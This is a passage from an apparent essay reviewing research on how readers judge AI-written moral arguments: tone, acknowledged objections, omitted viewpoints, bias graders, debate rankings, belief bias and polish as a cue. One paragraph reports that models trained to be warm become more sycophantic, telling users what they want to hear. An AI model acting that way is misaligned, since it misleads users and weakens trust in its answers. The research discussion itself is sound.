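Zhang and Zhao (2026) did vary tone in a moral setting, in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. The 447 participants, mostly young, urban and well-educated people in China, each chatted with a chatbot about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was either warm, expressing care and using emojis, or competent, meaning formal, logical and efficient. Participants then read a dilemma involving either a threat to lives or less serious harm. The chatbot gave a scripted answer that either accepted harm to some people for a greater benefit or refused to cause harm.

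The effect of the chatbot's style depended on the stakes. Style alone did not strongly affect whether people saw the chatbot as capable of moral choices or moral feelings. When the stakes were low, people tended to see the warm chatbot as more caring and trustworthy. When lives were at stake, they saw the competent chatbot as more capable of moral choices and moral feelings, particularly if it recommended the sacrifice. Zhang thinks people expect a careful, reasoned manner when a decision is grave.

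If that is right, the best tone for an argument about the death penalty may not be the best one for an argument about a promise to an uncle, and it would be a mistake to generalize the effect of "warmth" from one kind of dilemma to all of them. However, Zhang and Zhao's participants rated the chatbot rather than its argument, and someone can think an adviser is caring but its reasoning is poor.

Confident, formal prose might still influence moral judgments indirectly, by making the writer seem intelligent, which could in turn make the writer's moral views seem better. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants on whether people infer an AI's morality from its intelligence. People expected an AI to be more moral when researchers presented it as more intelligent. In Aharoni's experiment, GPT-4's lead over the students was largest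 on intelligence. Each step is plausible, but no single experiment has tested the whole sequence on written arguments.

Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, found a similar link in a survey of 758 people, nearly all of them university students in Malaysia. Respondents who thought chatbots were intelligent or likeable also tended to think they were better at telling right from wrong. The links were small, and they are only correlations between answers to one questionnaire, in which people imagined asking a chatbot for advice. One question asked whether chatbots communicate "smoothly and elegantly", but Liew and colleagues dropped it because it didn't fit well with the others on its scale, so the survey provides little evidence about polished prose.

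When people compare a warm model with a formal one in everyday use, they may be comparing different arguments as well as different tones. Developers increasingly train models to have warm personalities, and *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) suggests that this can make models less accurate and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Zhang and Zhao avoided this problem in their experiment by scripting the chatbot's moral answers.

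## Does the appearance of balance earn undeserved trust?

An argument can also gain trust by mentioning the other side. Some of that trust is probably undeserved, because readers approve of answers that look balanced, and language models' answers often leave out views that people hold. A direct test would vary the strength of the objection an argument mentions and measure how much readers trust the argument. None of the studies below did that, so the evidence is indirect.

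### Mentioning an objection and answering it

A one-sided message gives only reasons for its conclusion. A two-sided message also mentions opposing arguments. It is refutational if it answers them and non-refutational if it does not. The table gives an example of all three types, using the earlier dilemma about a laptop promised to an uncle for $200.

| Message | Example |
|---|---|
| One-sided | "You should sell your uncle the laptop for $200, because you promised." |
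| Non-refutational two-sided | "You could get $300 for it online. Still, you should sell it to your uncle for $200, because you promised." |
| Refutational two-sided | "You could get $300 for it online. But a promise that lapses when a better offer comes along is no use to the person who relied on it. You should sell it to your uncle for $200." |

*Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarizes communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of experiments comparing one-sided messages with refutational and non-refutational two-sided messages. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones across 42 studies (r = .08), while non-refutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones across 65 studies (r = −.05). Both effects are small, equivalent to differences of about 0.16 and 0.10 standard deviations with groups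 of equal size.

The 1999 review also found that refutational messages seemed more credible than one-sided ones, as did non-refutational messages in advertising. Admitting a drawback can therefore make a message more credible without making it more persuasive.

O'Keefe's explanation for the difference in persuasion is that a writer who mentions an objection without answering it gives readers a reason to reject the conclusion. Readers who had never thought of the $300 offer now have something to weigh against the promise, and no reply to it. Answering the objection gives them a reply, and also helps persuade readers who already had the objection in mind.

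These averages are a poor guide to any single message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the 107 studies together and found almost no average difference between two-sided and one-sided messages (r = −.002), as one would expect when two opposite effects are pooled. They also estimated that the result of a new study would probably fall between −.28 and .27, so a two-sided message could easily do better or worse than a one-sided one.

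### Real balance and its appearance

A balanced argument states the strongest opposing reasons and weighs them. It need not give both sides equal space or reach a neutral conclusion, since sometimes one side has much better reasons. An argument merely looks balanced if it concedes a weak objection and then dismisses it, or if it discusses "both sides" before giving a verdict that the discussion did not affect.

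O'Keefe counts a message as refutational if it tries to refute an opposing argument, however weak that argument is. So a writer might get the persuasive advantage of a refutational message by choosing an objection that is easy to answer.

Medical advice offers some evidence about verdicts that follow a discussion of both sides. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Both options were medically reasonable but favoured different values, such as respecting the patient's wishes or preventing harm. The models' answers mentioned most of the values on each side, averaging 0.86 out of 1 for coverage.

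The researchers put each dilemma to each model ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. Twenty-five doctors disagreed much more. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models were at least as consistent where the doctors were divided. A patient who read one of these answers would see both sides discussed, but would not learn from the firm recommendation that doctors were split.

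A fixed verdict may still come from real weighing, since weighing the same reasons again should lead to the same conclusion. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the values at stake in a dilemma, three models changed their recommendations 23% of the time, compared with less than 9% when only the wording changed. So the values made some difference, but most recommendations stayed the same even after the reversal.

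Chandak and colleagues also measured how much of each answer was about each value, and the average score was lower, at 0.61. They suggest that models may write more sentences about the option they choose. But the score combines the two sides, so it can't show which side got more attention.

### Which arguments models leave out

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and models on the same public debate questions. The human essays were 1,039 short ones from 195 debates in the New York Times and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the Boston Review. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 23,381 essays.

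The models wrote under three sets of instructions. They were given only the debate question, told to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, or given one human writer's main argument, background and tone and told to write from that person's perspective. Another model then identified each essay's main argument and judged which ones overlapped. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs by hand, and each one's judgments of whether the overlap was substantial matched the model's for 93% of the pairs.

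When the models were given only the question, they nearly always converged. In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Others argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred and has little to do with neurosis.

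The models' shared answer sounds balanced because it includes a concession to each side. But the answer is about how much cleaning is enough, and several of the human writers were not discussing that.

Asking for variety helped, but a typical model still recovered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human main arguments. All five models together recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people made, but only 67.8% of those that one person made. The arguments they missed were more likely to involve specific examples or narrow proposals.

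The models also made arguments that none of the human writers had made. When the models were asked for variety, these accounted for about 40% to 52% of their main arguments, depending on the model. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, all five models argued that the movement of tech workers into government is a necessary correction to failing public services, which no human contributor had argued. Human contributors raised the industry's lobbying for more work visas and its lack of demographic diversity, but none of the models mentioned either.

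In debates with two clear sides, models asked for variety supported the proposition in 49.6% of their essays, close to the human figure of 49.7%. A reader who counted essays for and against would have found nothing wrong, even though a typical model's essays lacked about half of the arguments humans made.

Kim and colleagues also describe the models' arguments as hedged. In the Silicon Valley debate, all five begin with "While" and set a benefit against a risk. But these sentences are summaries written by the model that picked out the main arguments. Its summary of one human's argument begins the same way, so the "While" may partly reflect how that model writes summaries. The stance of the essays is better evidence of hedging. In two-sided debates, 76.1% of human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the essays that models wrote from the question alone.

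Kim and colleagues measured the diversity of arguments, not their quality, so the study doesn't show that the missing arguments were good. An argument may be unique because nobody else found it convincing. The newspaper also invited its contributors, and its editors presumably wanted people who would say different things. Still, the results are a reason to expect that a model asked for the main objection to a view will give a common one, which may not be the strongest.

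### Do measures of even-handedness detect omissions?

Readers respond to the appearance of neutrality. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge 24 models' answers on political topics, collecting 180,126 judgments. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and people saw them as more neutral. A model can express ambivalence without adding any argument from the other side, though the ambivalence in these answers may have been justified.

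Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested one layout for balanced answers. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers to questions on 20 political issues, including abortion and gun control. GPT-5.4 wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

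| Answer | Readers on the conservative side | Readers on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Readers approved of the balanced answer only slightly less than one that took their own side. Stray and colleagues treat this as good news, since people who disagree could trust the same source. But some readers objected to the format. One wrote that there is no place for school vouchers and that the issue does not have two sides.

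The fairness ratings are more worrying because readers rated an answer that argued only for their own side at least as fair as the balanced one, although the difference was no more than 2%. Their ratings of approval, bias, fairness, summary quality and whether the answer included their view were also strongly correlated with one another. Readers seem to have formed one general impression, so a high fairness rating is weak evidence that the answer leaves out nothing important.

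This study includes a partial check for omissions, because people on each side rated an answer that was supposed to include their case. They could have said so if their paragraph was obviously weak, but someone who doesn't know the best argument for their own position won't notice that it's missing.

AI companies mostly use models as judges. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. A model grades each pair of answers for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Anthropic reports that two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 95% and 96%.

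For a separate score on opposing perspectives, the grader looks for words such as "however" and "although" and for direct statements of the opposing view. Llama 4 did almost as well as Grok 4 on this score (31% against 34%) but far worse on even-handedness (66% against 96%), so a model can acknowledge the other side without treating both sides alike. Many of the requests were for persuasive essays, where the user may have wanted the other side left out.

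Neither score would reliably reveal a missing argument. If a model omits the best argument from both answers, the answers will still match. If it omits the best argument from only one, the grader has to identify what is missing, and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to produce the same arguments. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness grades, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. This shows that the graders are consistent, but graders that miss the same arguments would also agree.

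OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to the problem. One of its five kinds of bias, "asymmetric coverage", includes omitting legitimate viewpoints, and was among the three most common in the company's tests on about 500 questions. But GPT-5 graded the answers, so the same worry applies. An answer could also mention every viewpoint but argue one of them poorly.

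Model graders may misread even what a text says explicitly. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains and misclassify concessive structures ("although A, B"). A developer who rewards balance also has to guard against empty versions of it. The grading instructions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) include a separate score for helpfulness, so that a model cannot do well by being shallow or noncommittal.

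To detect an omission, a test needs a list of what could have been said that does not come from the model. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built one from people. They asked 1,208 Americans to write down their views on political and personal questions, vote on one another's statements, and rate how well eight models' answers represented their own perspective. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The score for an answer is then:

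Coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

If six viewpoints exist on gun control and an answer represents two, its coverage is 0.33. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Coverage reached only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models represented it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues then compared their scores with Westwood's ratings of slant. Models that readers saw as more neutral tended to cover *fewer* viewpoints (r = −.41). Bland centrist answers may seem neutral because they leave out anything contentious. But only seven models were in both studies, so a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

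*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them an answer covers. Answers covered fewer claims when the model was told what the user believed. People who state their opinion before asking for both sides may therefore get less of the other side.

A longer list of viewpoints is not always better, since some claims that people make are false or silly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking that viewpoints are valid as well as counting them. It also notes that looking separately at rarely held views can reveal omissions that don't show up in an overall score. None of these tests measures whether an answer includes the *strongest* argument for each view, because that requires somebody to judge the arguments.

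### Are readers right to reward acknowledged objections?

A defender of these readers could reply that acknowledging objections is an intellectual virtue. Writers have a duty to defend their claims, and O'Keefe points out that answering objections is both good conduct and, on average, persuasive. Dialectical quality in Wachsmuth's taxonomy includes rebutting foreseeable counterarguments. An argument that answers a serious objection is better supported than one that ignores it, so readers who rate it higher are not making a mistake.

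That reply is right about real balance, but not about the mere appearance of it. An argument that answers a serious objection deserves credit because it has passed a test, whereas answering a weak objection doesn't test it and may leave readers thinking that the other side has nothing better. John Stuart Mill, whom Stray and colleagues cite, wanted people to meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form".

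Even a weak concession may be evidence that a human writer has thought the case through, because people who bother to mention the other side have probably considered it. Readers can infer much less from a model's concession, since a model can add one to any argument on request, just as it can adopt a confident tone. None of the studies above measured the size of this difference.

### Would an informed opponent recognize the objection?

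A reader can check for real balance by asking whether an informed opponent would accept the stated objection as their best. Anthropic sets a similar aim for Claude, which should be able to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. This invented passage adds a concession to the death-penalty argument from the first section:

> Some people are so angry at murderers that they want them dead, and their anger is easy to understand. But anger is a poor guide to justice. Every person has a right to life, so the state should never execute anyone.

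The passage mentions an objection and answers it, so it is refutational. But an informed supporter of the death penalty would not accept anger as the best case for it. They would more likely say that murderers forfeit their right to life, much as kidnappers forfeit their right to go free, and the passage does not answer that argument.

A better version would state the forfeiture objection and reply to it, perhaps by noting that courts sometimes convict innocent people, who have forfeited nothing. The argument would then depend on how often courts make mistakes, and the opponent could answer that prison also punishes the innocent. This would give the reader a real disagreement to think about, which the original passage obscured.

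Opponents may disagree about which objection is best. Another supporter of executions might care most about deterrence, so a passage that answers only the forfeiture objection could still omit something important. The check also requires knowing what informed opponents say. The same model can be asked for objections, but it may produce only the most common ones. Something written by a person who holds the opposing view is a safer source, and a second advocate assigned to argue the other side may be too.

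## Do the arguments people prefer also reason better?

People's preferences seem to be a weak guide to how well an argument is reasoned. In one debating study, readers preferred every language model to every human, but a human ranked first under formal rules of debate. This evidence is imperfect because winning under those rules isn't the same as reasoning soundly. Good prose can be a fair sign of good reasoning when it takes the writer effort, but language models have made it easy to produce.

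### Two rankings of the same debaters

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared readers' preferences with a separate measure of success in debate. They built PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and models debate in ordinary language while software applies Henry Prakken's formal theory of persuasive dialogue. The software sorts each sentence into one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking for the opponent's view, conceding, or retracting. It also tracks the claims each debater has accepted. A debater wins if the opponent concedes the debater's opening claim or retracts their own.

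The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students from the University of Liverpool and nine versions of three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). They argued for left-wing or right-wing positions on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of the 192 debates, 144 were between two models, 36 between a human and a model, and 12 between two humans. The students did not know whether they were facing a person or a machine.

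Another 3,234 people then read pairs of four-turn excerpts and chose the speaker with the more persuasive arguments. Both speakers in a pair took the same political side. The Bradley-Terry model described earlier converted these 9,702 judgments into one ranking and the debate results into the other.

In the crowd's ranking, all nine model versions came above all 13 students. In the formal ranking, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. (The paper's text gives six, but its table lists five.) The two rankings agreed moderately (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.41).

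Each model debated in three versions. The basic version wrote its replies directly. In the multi-agent version, several copies of the model proposed sentences and another copy picked the most persuasive, using criteria such as tone, clarity and emotional impact. The third version could also look up arguments in a database of political debate.

| Model | Version | Place in crowd's ranking | Place in formal ranking |
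|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 3 | 4 |
| | Multi-agent | 5 | 11 |
| | Multi-agent with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | Basic | 9 | 12 |
| | Multi-agent | 4 | 3 |
| | Multi-agent with database | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium | Basic | 8 | 2 |
| | Multi-agent | 7 | 8 |
| | Multi-agent with database | 6 | 5 |

For all three models, the version with the database did better with the crowd than the basic version, but worse in the formal ranking. One would expect this if choosing sentences for tone and emotional impact pleases readers without helping to win debates. But some of the differences are only two or three places, and Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests.

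The models also did better in the formal ranking than the headline result suggests. Students filled the bottom eight places, and the models' average place was 8th, compared with 14th for the students. The two rankings agree mostly because the models did better than the students in both. Among the students alone, the correlation between the two rankings, based on published places, is only about 0.04. The crowd's two favorite students came 20th and 21st in the formal ranking, and its least favorite came 10th. Chance may explain much of this, since the students averaged fewer than five debates each.

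### What a win measures

Under these rules, a debater who never concedes or retracts cannot lose, while one who concedes to a good objection will lose even if they reasoned better than their opponent throughout. The models' instructions also ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, which may have led the models to do both less often.

A debate ended when a model judged that it had conceded the other side's opening claim or withdrawn its own, and some models may do so more readily than others. GPT-4o classified the students' sentences, and in a test on 60 sentences its average F1 score across the six moves was only about 0.60. However, most of its mistakes came from confusing "why" questions with other questions, which does not directly decide who wins.

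The two rankings are also partly based on different text. The crowd read four turns from each debate, which may not have included the exchange that settled it. Debates that reached the limit of 30 minutes (with a human) or 40 turns counted as draws, worth half a win to each side.

The study covered one political topic, and some of the students said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. Mistral Medium's second place is especially uncertain because its basic version never faced a human. All three models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer models may concede more or less often.

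Robinson and colleagues think the models did better with the crowd because of their fluency, clear structure and confident framing. That is plausible, but the study did not vary any of these features. It does show that readers' preferences can differ from results under one set of rules. Success under those rules does not make an argument sound, because a debater can extract a concession with a false premise or lose while defending a true one.

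The crowd's ranking reflects a shared taste, since left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers all produced nearly the same one overall. Individual readers still often disagreed about a pair of excerpts (alpha = 0.19). Right-leaning readers' ranking was somewhat closer to the formal one than the other groups' were, but that group was much smaller, so this may be chance.

### Bad arguments for believable conclusions

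Readers may also prefer an argument because they already believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. PERSUASIO largely avoided this bias by pairing speakers from the same side, but most comparisons of moral arguments do not avoid it.

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave undergraduates short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed. One argument was roughly that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, because the only addictive things could be expensive cigarettes.

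The researchers varied whether the argument was valid and whether its conclusion was believable. The table shows the share of people who accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
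| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The best-known result is that people accepted 92% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but the rate was about two-thirds in the two larger experiments. In the third experiment, people were instructed twice to say yes only if the conclusion followed logically, so a misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain much of the effect. People still accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones in all three experiments.

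Later work casts doubt on whether people are better at logic when they disbelieve the conclusion, as they appear to be in these figures. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) analysed 22 studies with 993 participants. It found that a believable conclusion makes people readier to call an argument valid, whether or not it is, but does not generally change how well they can tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

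A moral version might go like this:

> All cruel punishments are wrong. The death penalty is wrong. Therefore, the death penalty is cruel.

Many opponents of executions would accept all three sentences and might not notice that the third does not follow from the first two. The error is easier to see in another example. All cruel punishments are wrong, and fining an innocent person ten pounds is wrong, but it would be odd to conclude that the fine is cruel.

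Belief bias affects how people judge everyday arguments as well as logic puzzles. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites many studies finding that people think an argument is better when its claims fit their own attitudes. In Aharoni's study of moral explanations, participants agreed with GPT-4 more often than with the students, and some may have rated its reasoning higher for that reason. Readers who like both the conclusion and the prose also have little reason to look for gaps in the argument.

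Using a model to judge the arguments does not necessarily remove the problem. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found a similar weakness in an earlier generation of models.

### Picking out the facts that matter

So far the evidence concerns arguments as a whole. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked people to judge moral reasoning one part at a time. For each pair of answers to a moral scenario, the judges said which was better at:

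- identifying the morally relevant features
- weighing their importance
- explaining why they matter
- reaching a clear conclusion
- noticing what further information would help

In the first experiment, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and members of the public answered 12 scenarios from published research. The models were compared with the best of four to six public answers to each scenario, which was harder to beat than an average answer. In the judgments of 590 people, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five questions, and each did significantly better on at least one. GPT-4o did significantly better on four, more than any other model. Its score for identifying relevant features implies that it would beat the public's answer on that question about 58% of the time.

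Scenarios like these usually leave out most irrelevant detail, so their writers have already done part of the work of picking out the relevant facts. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and removed morally loaded language that might give the answer away. A new group of 586 people judged the answers. The table shows how often three of the models would beat the public's answer on identifying relevant features, calculated from the published scores.

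| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |

The other three models did not differ significantly from the public on this question in the second experiment. No model differed significantly from the public on explaining why features matter or on reaching a clear conclusion. So where models were weaker, it was mostly in noticing what was important.

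This result is some of the better evidence that judges respond to more than style. The models presumably wrote in much the same way in both experiments, so if judges had been rewarding only polish, the models should have kept their lead.

There are other possible explanations, however. Each score compares a model's answers with the public's, and the second experiment used answers from new people. If those answers were better, the models would look worse by comparison. The judges also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. Nobody had listed the relevant facts in advance, so the judges decided for themselves what was relevant. The experiment therefore still measures perceived quality, though in finer detail.

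Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that style may have influenced the judges. They suggest having models rephrase the human answers, or humans rephrase the model answers, which would supply the missing combinations Q(H, M) and Q(M, H).

The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, which the judges rated no higher than the public's. Philosophers may reason no better than a thoughtful member of the public about everyday dilemmas, or their reasoning may have been better in ways the judges did not recognize. We can't tell which from ratings alone, and the second possibility would be a problem for any study that relies on them.

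### Sounding morally mature

The way an argument is written may also affect scores meant to measure how advanced someone's moral reasoning is. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1), through respect for law and social order (stage 4), to universal ethical principles (stage 6). Thirteen models answered six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife, and other models assigned a stage to each answer.

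The judges put 86% of the answers at stage 5 or 6, compared with roughly 20% for people. Telling the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. Answers with more complex sentences (r = .55) or higher scores for semantic density (r = .61) tended to get a higher stage. Coherence did not predict the stage once the analysis included the other features.

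Kasat and colleagues call their explanation "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it. They found that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage, and that each model stayed at much the same stage from one dilemma to the next, whereas people vary.

I don't think either finding is strong evidence. Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their verdicts. Someone at any stage can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it alone, so it is unclear what makes a choice low-stage. As for consistency, a careful moral thinker may also apply the same kind of principle to different cases. Kasat and colleagues themselves note that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what companies train their models to say, so high scores may reflect little beyond that resemblance.

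The correlations with sentence complexity and semantic density are more useful here because they suggest that an evaluator using a respectable-looking scale can still reward vocabulary. But the evaluators were models, so human readers might do better, and more sophisticated reasoning may need more complicated sentences. A high stage also doesn't make an argument sound. "The law forbids it, and the law is fair" may be a good argument, while an appeal to human dignity may be irrelevant to the conclusion.

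### Is good style an honest sign of good thought?

One defense of preferring polished arguments is that good style usually goes with good thinking, because a writer who hasn't worked out how the premises fit together will struggle to explain them clearly. The link between arrangement and cogency in Wachsmuth's scores fits this idea, but it has other explanations.

Whether the defence works depends on how reliably polish indicates a sound argument, which is called its cue validity. Suppose people write 200 arguments, half of them sound, and polish 70 of the sound ones and 30 of the unsound ones. Then 70 of the 100 polished arguments are sound, so a reader who trusts polish will be right more often than not.

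Now suppose that a machine writes 200 arguments, again half of them sound, and polishes 95% of each kind. This produces 95 polished sound arguments and 95 polished unsound ones. A polished argument therefore has a 50% chance of being sound, the same as an argument picked at random from all 200, so polish doesn't help the reader judge soundness.

| Arguments | Polished and sound | Polished and unsound | Chance that a polished argument is sound |
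|---|---|---|---|
| 200 by people | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 200 by a machine | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| All 400 mixed together | 165 | 125 | 57% |

The last row describes a reader who doesn't know who wrote each argument. For this reader, polish has lost most of its value as evidence of a sound argument, even when a person wrote it. Because of the machine's output, a person who carefully wrote a sound argument now gets less credit for it. Rough prose still suggests an unsound argument in this example, since most of the unpolished arguments come from people and most of those are unsound.

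These percentages are invented, and I know of no study that has measured them for moral arguments. The figure of 95% for both kinds may be too pessimistic if models write less clearly when they have to defend a bad conclusion. Still, a model can polish a text without fixing its reasoning. In one example from Huber and Niklaus's rewriting study, a model tidied up a student's essay but left in the claim about cars driving down stairs.

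Style may still help readers distinguish a strong model from a weak one, if the strong one both writes and reasons better. A preference for polished text could therefore be right on average across many writers but useless for choosing between two arguments by the same model. In the calculation above, if 80% of a model's arguments are sound, a polished one also has an 80% chance of being sound, so the reader's confidence should come from the model's record and not from the prose.

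### When good letters became cheap

Job applications show what can happen to a cue when machines make it easy to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send an employer a short proposal and a price. They compared applications sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with later ones. A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it was tailored to the job.

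Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application got higher scores for their proposals, and among workers who were hired, those with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have known this, since a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

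In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that wrote proposals with one click. Proposals written with it averaged a score of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the tool's users, those who spent longer on an application tended to get lower scores. The score no longer predicted five-star work, and its value to employers fell to $14.85 per standard deviation.

The proposals' scores varied more than before, so employers could still see differences between them, but they could learn little from those differences about who would do the job well.

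The comparison with moral arguments is inexact. Before ChatGPT, employers valued signs that the worker had read the job post and understood the task. The rest of the score, which covered clear English, a professional tone, and mentions of relevant skills and experience, had no clear effect on whom they hired. Polish in the narrow sense may therefore have been a poor cue even then. The nearest equivalent to tailoring in a moral argument is close attention to the details of the case, and a model can easily produce at least the appearance of that too.

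Galdin and Silbert also used an economic model to simulate a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often than before and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform but measured tailoring differently, by the words a letter shared with the job post. After the tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, much as in the mixed row of the table above. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, though their data ended about five months after the launch.

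Employers adapted by relying more on workers' reputation scores, which summarize their past work on the platform. The correlation between these scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Experienced employers also discounted tailored letters more than inexperienced ones did, perhaps because they knew the applicants better.

Readers of moral arguments are less able to adapt than employers are. An employer who trusts a well-written letter and gets bad work finds out within days, and can check the next applicant's history. Readers have no such test for a disputed moral premise.

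## Do philosophers, judges and other trained readers resist these cues?

Training seems to protect readers from some irrelevant cues but not others. Neuroscience experts did not rate bad explanations more highly when they included irrelevant neuroscience. But the wording and order of questions shifted professional philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other academics'. In the most direct study, ethics experts read machine-written moral advice, but the study was too small to show whether they resist its style.

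A trained reader might be better at recognizing machine-written text, discounting its style, or finding its errors, but having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. For example, the argument discussed earlier concludes that the death penalty is cruel because all cruel punishments are wrong and the death penalty is wrong. A reader could recognize a model's prose, give it no credit for fluency, and still not notice that the conclusion doesn't follow. Another reader could spot the fallacy without suspecting that a machine wrote the argument.

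### Ethics experts and the columnist

Dillion's comparison of GPT-4o with the columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah used only lay readers. The Wharton study, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also recruited MBA students and a panel of pastors, academics and a rabbi. The study appeared in 2026, but these readers gave their answers in autumn 2023, and the model was GPT-4.

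The researchers wanted people to compare the advice and not the writing, so they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate and told it to write in the first person, in three or four long paragraphs. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an earlier report on the same data, gives average lengths of 323 words for GPT-4 and 343 for Appiah. This is a much closer match than in Aharoni's experiment.

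The wording matched less closely, because the researchers adjusted their instructions only to get the format right. In one dilemma, a man has hidden from his spouse a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. GPT-4 wrote that dishonesty can "amplify into a chasm of mistrust" and that money does not buy happiness. The reply it was imitating discusses what Jewish law says about disinheriting a child, and whether threatening to do so amounts to coercion.

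Some participants saw both pieces of advice for each dilemma, without being told the source, and chose the one they found more useful. The intervals in the table are calculated from the study's published coefficients.

| Readers | Choices | Chose GPT-4's advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 517 | 59.6% | 53% to 67% |
| MBA students | 263 | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
| Ethics experts | 110 | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |

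Only 11 of the 17 experts made these choices. If the 110 choices had come from 110 different people, the interval would have run from about 46% to 65%. But an expert who likes GPT-4's approach to one dilemma will probably like it in others, so ten choices by one person carry less information than one choice each by ten people, and allowing for this widens the interval.

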